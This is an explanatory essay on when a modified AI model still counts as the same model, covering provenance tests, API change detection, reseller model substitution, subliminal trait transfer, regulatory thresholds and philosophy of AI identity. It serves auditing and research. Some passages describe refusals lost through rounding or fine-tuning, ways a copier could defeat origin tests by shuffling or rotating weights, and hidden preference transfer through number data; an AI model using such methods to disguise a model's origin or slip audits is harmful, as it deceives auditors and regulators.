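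Auditors could sensibly examine the deployed file in depth themselves and run automated tests on every rounded version, a sample of ordinary fine-tuning runs and some deliberate attempts to remove the safety behaviour. A company that sells fine-tuning through its own servers can also test each customer's model before it goes into use. With downloadable weights, that check is up to whoever changes the model.

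## When is a changed model still the same model?

Audit reports, regulatory approvals and research papers all refer to models by name. Once somebody changes a model's file, we need a rule for deciding whether the name still applies. The rule could require identical weights, identical function, a shared origin or similar behaviour.

Identical weights are the easiest to check, because a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file) changes if even one weight does. Under the function view introduced at the start, which *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* also adopts, two models are the same if they compute the same function. Two models share an origin if they inherit weights from the same training run. They behave similarly if they agree closely enough on some chosen tests.

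| Compared with the original | Identical weights | Identical function | Shared origin | Similar behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with hidden units renumbered | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rounded copy | No | No | Yes | Usually |
| Lightly fine-tuned copy | No | No | Yes | Depends on the test |
| Separately trained model with equal scores | No | No | No | Yes, on those tests |

Requiring identical weights is too strict for most purposes, since no user could tell the renumbered copy from the original. Requiring identical function is nearly as strict, because it rules out even rounding that people can't detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four language models from that of their 8-bit copies. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing, although the same kind of classifier can tell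 different models apart about 98% of the time. But some 4-bit copies in the last section had lost most of their refusals, so a rounded copy may match the original in style but not in safety.

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to whether a fine-tuned copy is still the same model. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) planted flaws in 18 small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. Claude Opus 5.5, reading only the weights and the clinical rules, repaired 16 of them, changing a median of 3 of the 433 weights. Renumbering the hidden units of such a network would change far more entries in the file without changing any of its decisions.

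The separately trained model passes only the behavioural rule, and only on the tests already run. Models from separate pretraining runs on the same data failed on noticeably different jailbreaks, so equal scores wouldn't justify transferring a safety approval from one to another.

### The drifting chain

Defining sameness by similarity also creates a logical problem. If A is the same model as B, and B is the same model as C, then A must be the same model as C. But A can be close to B, and B close to C, without A being close to C. Suppose two versions count as the same model when their weight vectors are at most 1 apart, and a developer makes three updates of length 0.6 in the same direction. Each update produces a version that counts as the same model as the one before, but the last version is 1.8 from the first and so counts as a different model.

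Updates in unrelated directions only slow the drift. Three perpendicular steps of 0.6 end 0.6√3, or about 1.04, from the starting point, which is still too far. Drift also accumulates when we measure behaviour instead of weights. If each update is allowed to lower the refusal rate by two points, ten updates can lower it by 20.

A developer could instead compare every version with a fixed reference, such as the last version that auditors examined in full. This stops the drift, but two versions that lie 0.9 from the reference on opposite sides would both pass despite being 1.8 apart. The rule is a sensible way to decide which versions an audit covers, but it doesn't make them all the same model.

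One could also count two versions as the same model if a series of small steps connects them. That rule is consistent but far too broad. One can divide the straight line between any two weight vectors with the same number of entries into steps shorter than 1, so every model with the same architecture would be the same model. To avoid this, the rule has to count only steps that somebody actually took, which makes it a form of shared origin.

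### Testing for a shared origin

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's origin to its random initial weights. It calls two models independent if their initial weights were drawn separately, even if both trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other.

Their first test relies on the symmetry between hidden units. Every ordering of the units is equally likely at the start, and training doesn't favor any ordering, so in two independent models, the fifth unit of one is no more likely to resemble the fifth unit of the other than any other unit. The test matches the most similar units across two models and checks whether they are in the same order. With four units, they would all be in the same order by chance once in 24 times. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units per layer, so even a modest tendency to keep the order is overwhelming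 evidence of a common origin. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test found all 69 pairs of related models, including those with Llemma, which had received further training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training budget.

Anyone who copies a model can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which *FNF* (2026) also considers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that aligns the units first. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it can trace parts of a model. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

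Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the need to align anything. For each feed-forward block they multiply the outgoing weight table by the incoming one, M = W_out W_in. Renumbering the hidden units reorders the columns of the first table and the rows of the second in the same way, so M doesn't change. Unrelated trained networks tend to have a similar component along the identity matrix I, which they remove:

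R = M − (tr M / d) I,

where d is the width of the table and tr M is the sum of its diagonal entries. The score is the average cosine between the two models' versions of R, after matching up the blocks.

In GPT-2-style models with about 30 million weights, rounded copies scored 0.999 on average and fine-tuned copies 0.980. Independent models scored 0.003, and students trained from scratch to imitate the original scored 0.002. Among public models, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 against its base model, while CodeLlama, which went through extensive further pretraining, scored 0.336. None of seven separately trained models of the same shape scored above 0.0004.

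This is strong evidence when nobody has tried to hide the connection. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the residual stream would destroy the similarity, but they argue that the learned scaling in popular models' normalisation steps prevents this. However, a copier could move that scaling into the neighbouring weight tables, as described earlier, and then rotate the stream, all without changing the outputs. The copy would probably look unrelated.

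A model's outputs can also reveal its origin. Language models remember text from late in training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a suspect model's memory shows this pattern for the random order in which the original model saw its data. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo models, the probability of an unrelated model matching the order so strongly was at most about one in 100 million. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the outputs themselves, which requires deciding how much agreement is enough. Agreement on 10% or 20% of outputs doesn't establish descent by itself, so the test checks whether the agreement is unusually high compared with that of control models.

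None of these tests establishes that two models are equally safe. For example, Llama-2 has the same origin as the fine-tuned version that stopped refusing 95% of harmful requests. Shared origin also doesn't always carry over from one pair of models to another. A merge of two separately trained models shares an origin with each of them, even though they share none with each other.

### Which model is behind the interface?

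Most users of commercial models never see the weights. They send prompts to an API and have to rely on the model name to know which model they are using. Nusrat and Nusrat accessed Claude Opus 5.5 through an undated alias instead of a dated version name, so they say their results describe the model as Anthropic served it on 2 November 2026. Someone who repeats the study with the same alias might get different weights.

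Researchers who monitor APIs use different definitions of an unchanged model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines it as one with exactly the same weights, but also lists a new system prompt, which alters no weights, among the changes to detect. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, require the same distribution of responses to every prompt, so a change of chip or software counts if it shifts the outputs. They mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on X. Each incident counts as a model change by their definition, even if the weights stayed the same.

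Their method sends the single letter "x" many times and compares the average log probabilities of the first token of the reply. It can detect one step of fine-tuning. In one small model, they measured the weight change from such a step as 0.000013, far less than the guaranteed radius of 0.0038 for Qwen2.5-7B. The team monitored 189 API endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. One provider replied that it makes changes regularly. The method can't tell a new model from new hardware, so some of the 37 may not be model changes.

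*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) uses a looser definition in its test for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. Honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, so the test accepts any output that the named model could plausibly produce under a range of these choices. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When another model answered a tenth of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

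Under ordinary user settings, the test detected the substitution of Qwen3.6-27B for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, 69% of the time when the answers came from one provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. How a provider serves a model can therefore affect such a test as much as which of two successive versions it serves.

Some resellers do seem to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found 17 of them in use in 187 research papers. Of 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the three resellers tested. A fingerprint can't prove which model gave an answer, but a gap of about 47 points is reason enough not to attribute the resellers'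 results to Gemini.

### Subliminal learning

Shared origin may also affect what one model can learn from another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved a certain animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the rest. The second copy often came to prefer the same animal. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning and did not find it between models with different starting points.

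Their explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise, depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher has since moved by a small amount Δ. Its output on an input x then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) is the table of slopes introduced earlier. One gradient step towards the teacher's output moves the student by

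ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ,

where η is the step size. Multiplying this move by Δ gives η‖J(x)Δ‖², which is never negative. Whatever x is about, the student doesn't move against the teacher's direction.

This guarantee applies to the move as a whole, not to every trait. In the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, suppose the teacher's weights change by Δ = (0.5, −0.2). The teacher's output on the input (1, 1) rises by 0.3, so training the student on that input raises both of its weights by 0.3η. The student's output on (0, 1) then rises, although the teacher's fell. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular preference passes to the student.

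In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on low-rank fine-tuning. The rank of a LoRA update limits how many independent directions it can use in each weight table. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% of the time without a system prompt.

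In November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues disputed this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, which was too low for the smallest. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the most transfer. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. They chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, so their results show what is possible more than what is typical, but they are enough to refute the claim that the effect needs LoRA.

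The case for needing a shared starting point has also weakened. Tang and colleagues used small Pythia models to train students on numbers generated by teachers that favored particular animals. The table gives the share of students with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control, and the median increase in that preference among those students, in percentage points.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain |
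|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

(The team had to train some of these models itself, after finding that public versions labelled as having different starting weights did not.)

Sharing the whole pretrained model clearly matters most. Random starting weights matter in Pythia, but in a family of OLMo models, sharing only the starting weights gave a smaller median gain (2.1 points) than sharing only the training data (3.4 points). For some skills, transfer between different models may fail altogether. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned to count letters from a teacher's unrelated text, reaching 59.8% accuracy, more than double its original score. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

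Subliminal learning is useful evidence that two models are connected, but a poor test of whether they are the same model. Transfer sometimes occurs between unrelated models and can fail between a model and its own copy. Early Pythia checkpoints barely transferred a preference to copies of themselves, and one later checkpoint transferred a preference more strongly to its successors than to its own copy.

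### New and modified models in law and company policy

Regulators need a rule for deciding who is responsible for a model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models identify the original developer's model by its origin. The model begins with its large pretraining run and remains the same model whatever the developer does to it afterwards. If another company modifies it significantly, that company takes on a provider's duties for the modification. As a rough threshold, the guidelines suggest counting a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

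An outside company that gave Llama 2 as much extra training as Llemma received would just cross that threshold. The brief harmful fine-tuning that removed Llama 2's refusals would fall far short of it, because the threshold is based on computing power rather than change in behaviour. The threshold may also let changes accumulate. If each company's work counts separately, three companies could each add 30% in turn without any of them crossing it.

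California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. It sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", but its test for whether a model is large enough to be covered includes the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run.

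The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with drift more directly. It called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one to undergo such an assessment, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A series of small updates therefore could not postpone an assessment indefinitely.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This commitment uses the strictest criterion for sameness, an identical weight vector. Users would also need the old system prompt and settings to get the old behaviour back.

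### What does the name refer to?

Some philosophers doubt that the name of an AI system refers to its weights. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. If so, two conversations with identical weights involve different entities, and one conversation could presumably continue with the same entity after the provider switched to a copy with rounded weights. *The Artificial Self* takes a more permissive view, on which one can coherently draw the boundary of an AI's identity around the instance, the model or the persona.

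According to Keeling and Street (2026), Jonathan Birch rejects the idea of a lasting conversational partner because several copies of a model may produce the replies in a single conversation, so no continuous mind corresponds to the character the user seems to meet. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, responds with the example of an online shopping cart, which lasts from page to page although no single machine holds it. The comparison shows that a virtual object can persist, but Birch's objection is about minds, and a shopping cart doesn't need one.

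The same post connects this dispute to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which examines similar gradual change in people. A person may have strong psychological connections to their self of last year, and that self to the one before, but few to the child they were fifty years ago. Parfit called the direct links connectedness and the overlapping chain continuity. Continuity alone can't settle identity, because a chain can branch. If two companies fine-tune the same released model, both results are continuous with it, but they differ from each other, so they can't both be the original. Parfit thought that in such cases identity matters less than which connections survive. An auditor who accepted that view would test which of the original's safety properties each version has kept, instead of asking whether either version is still the original.
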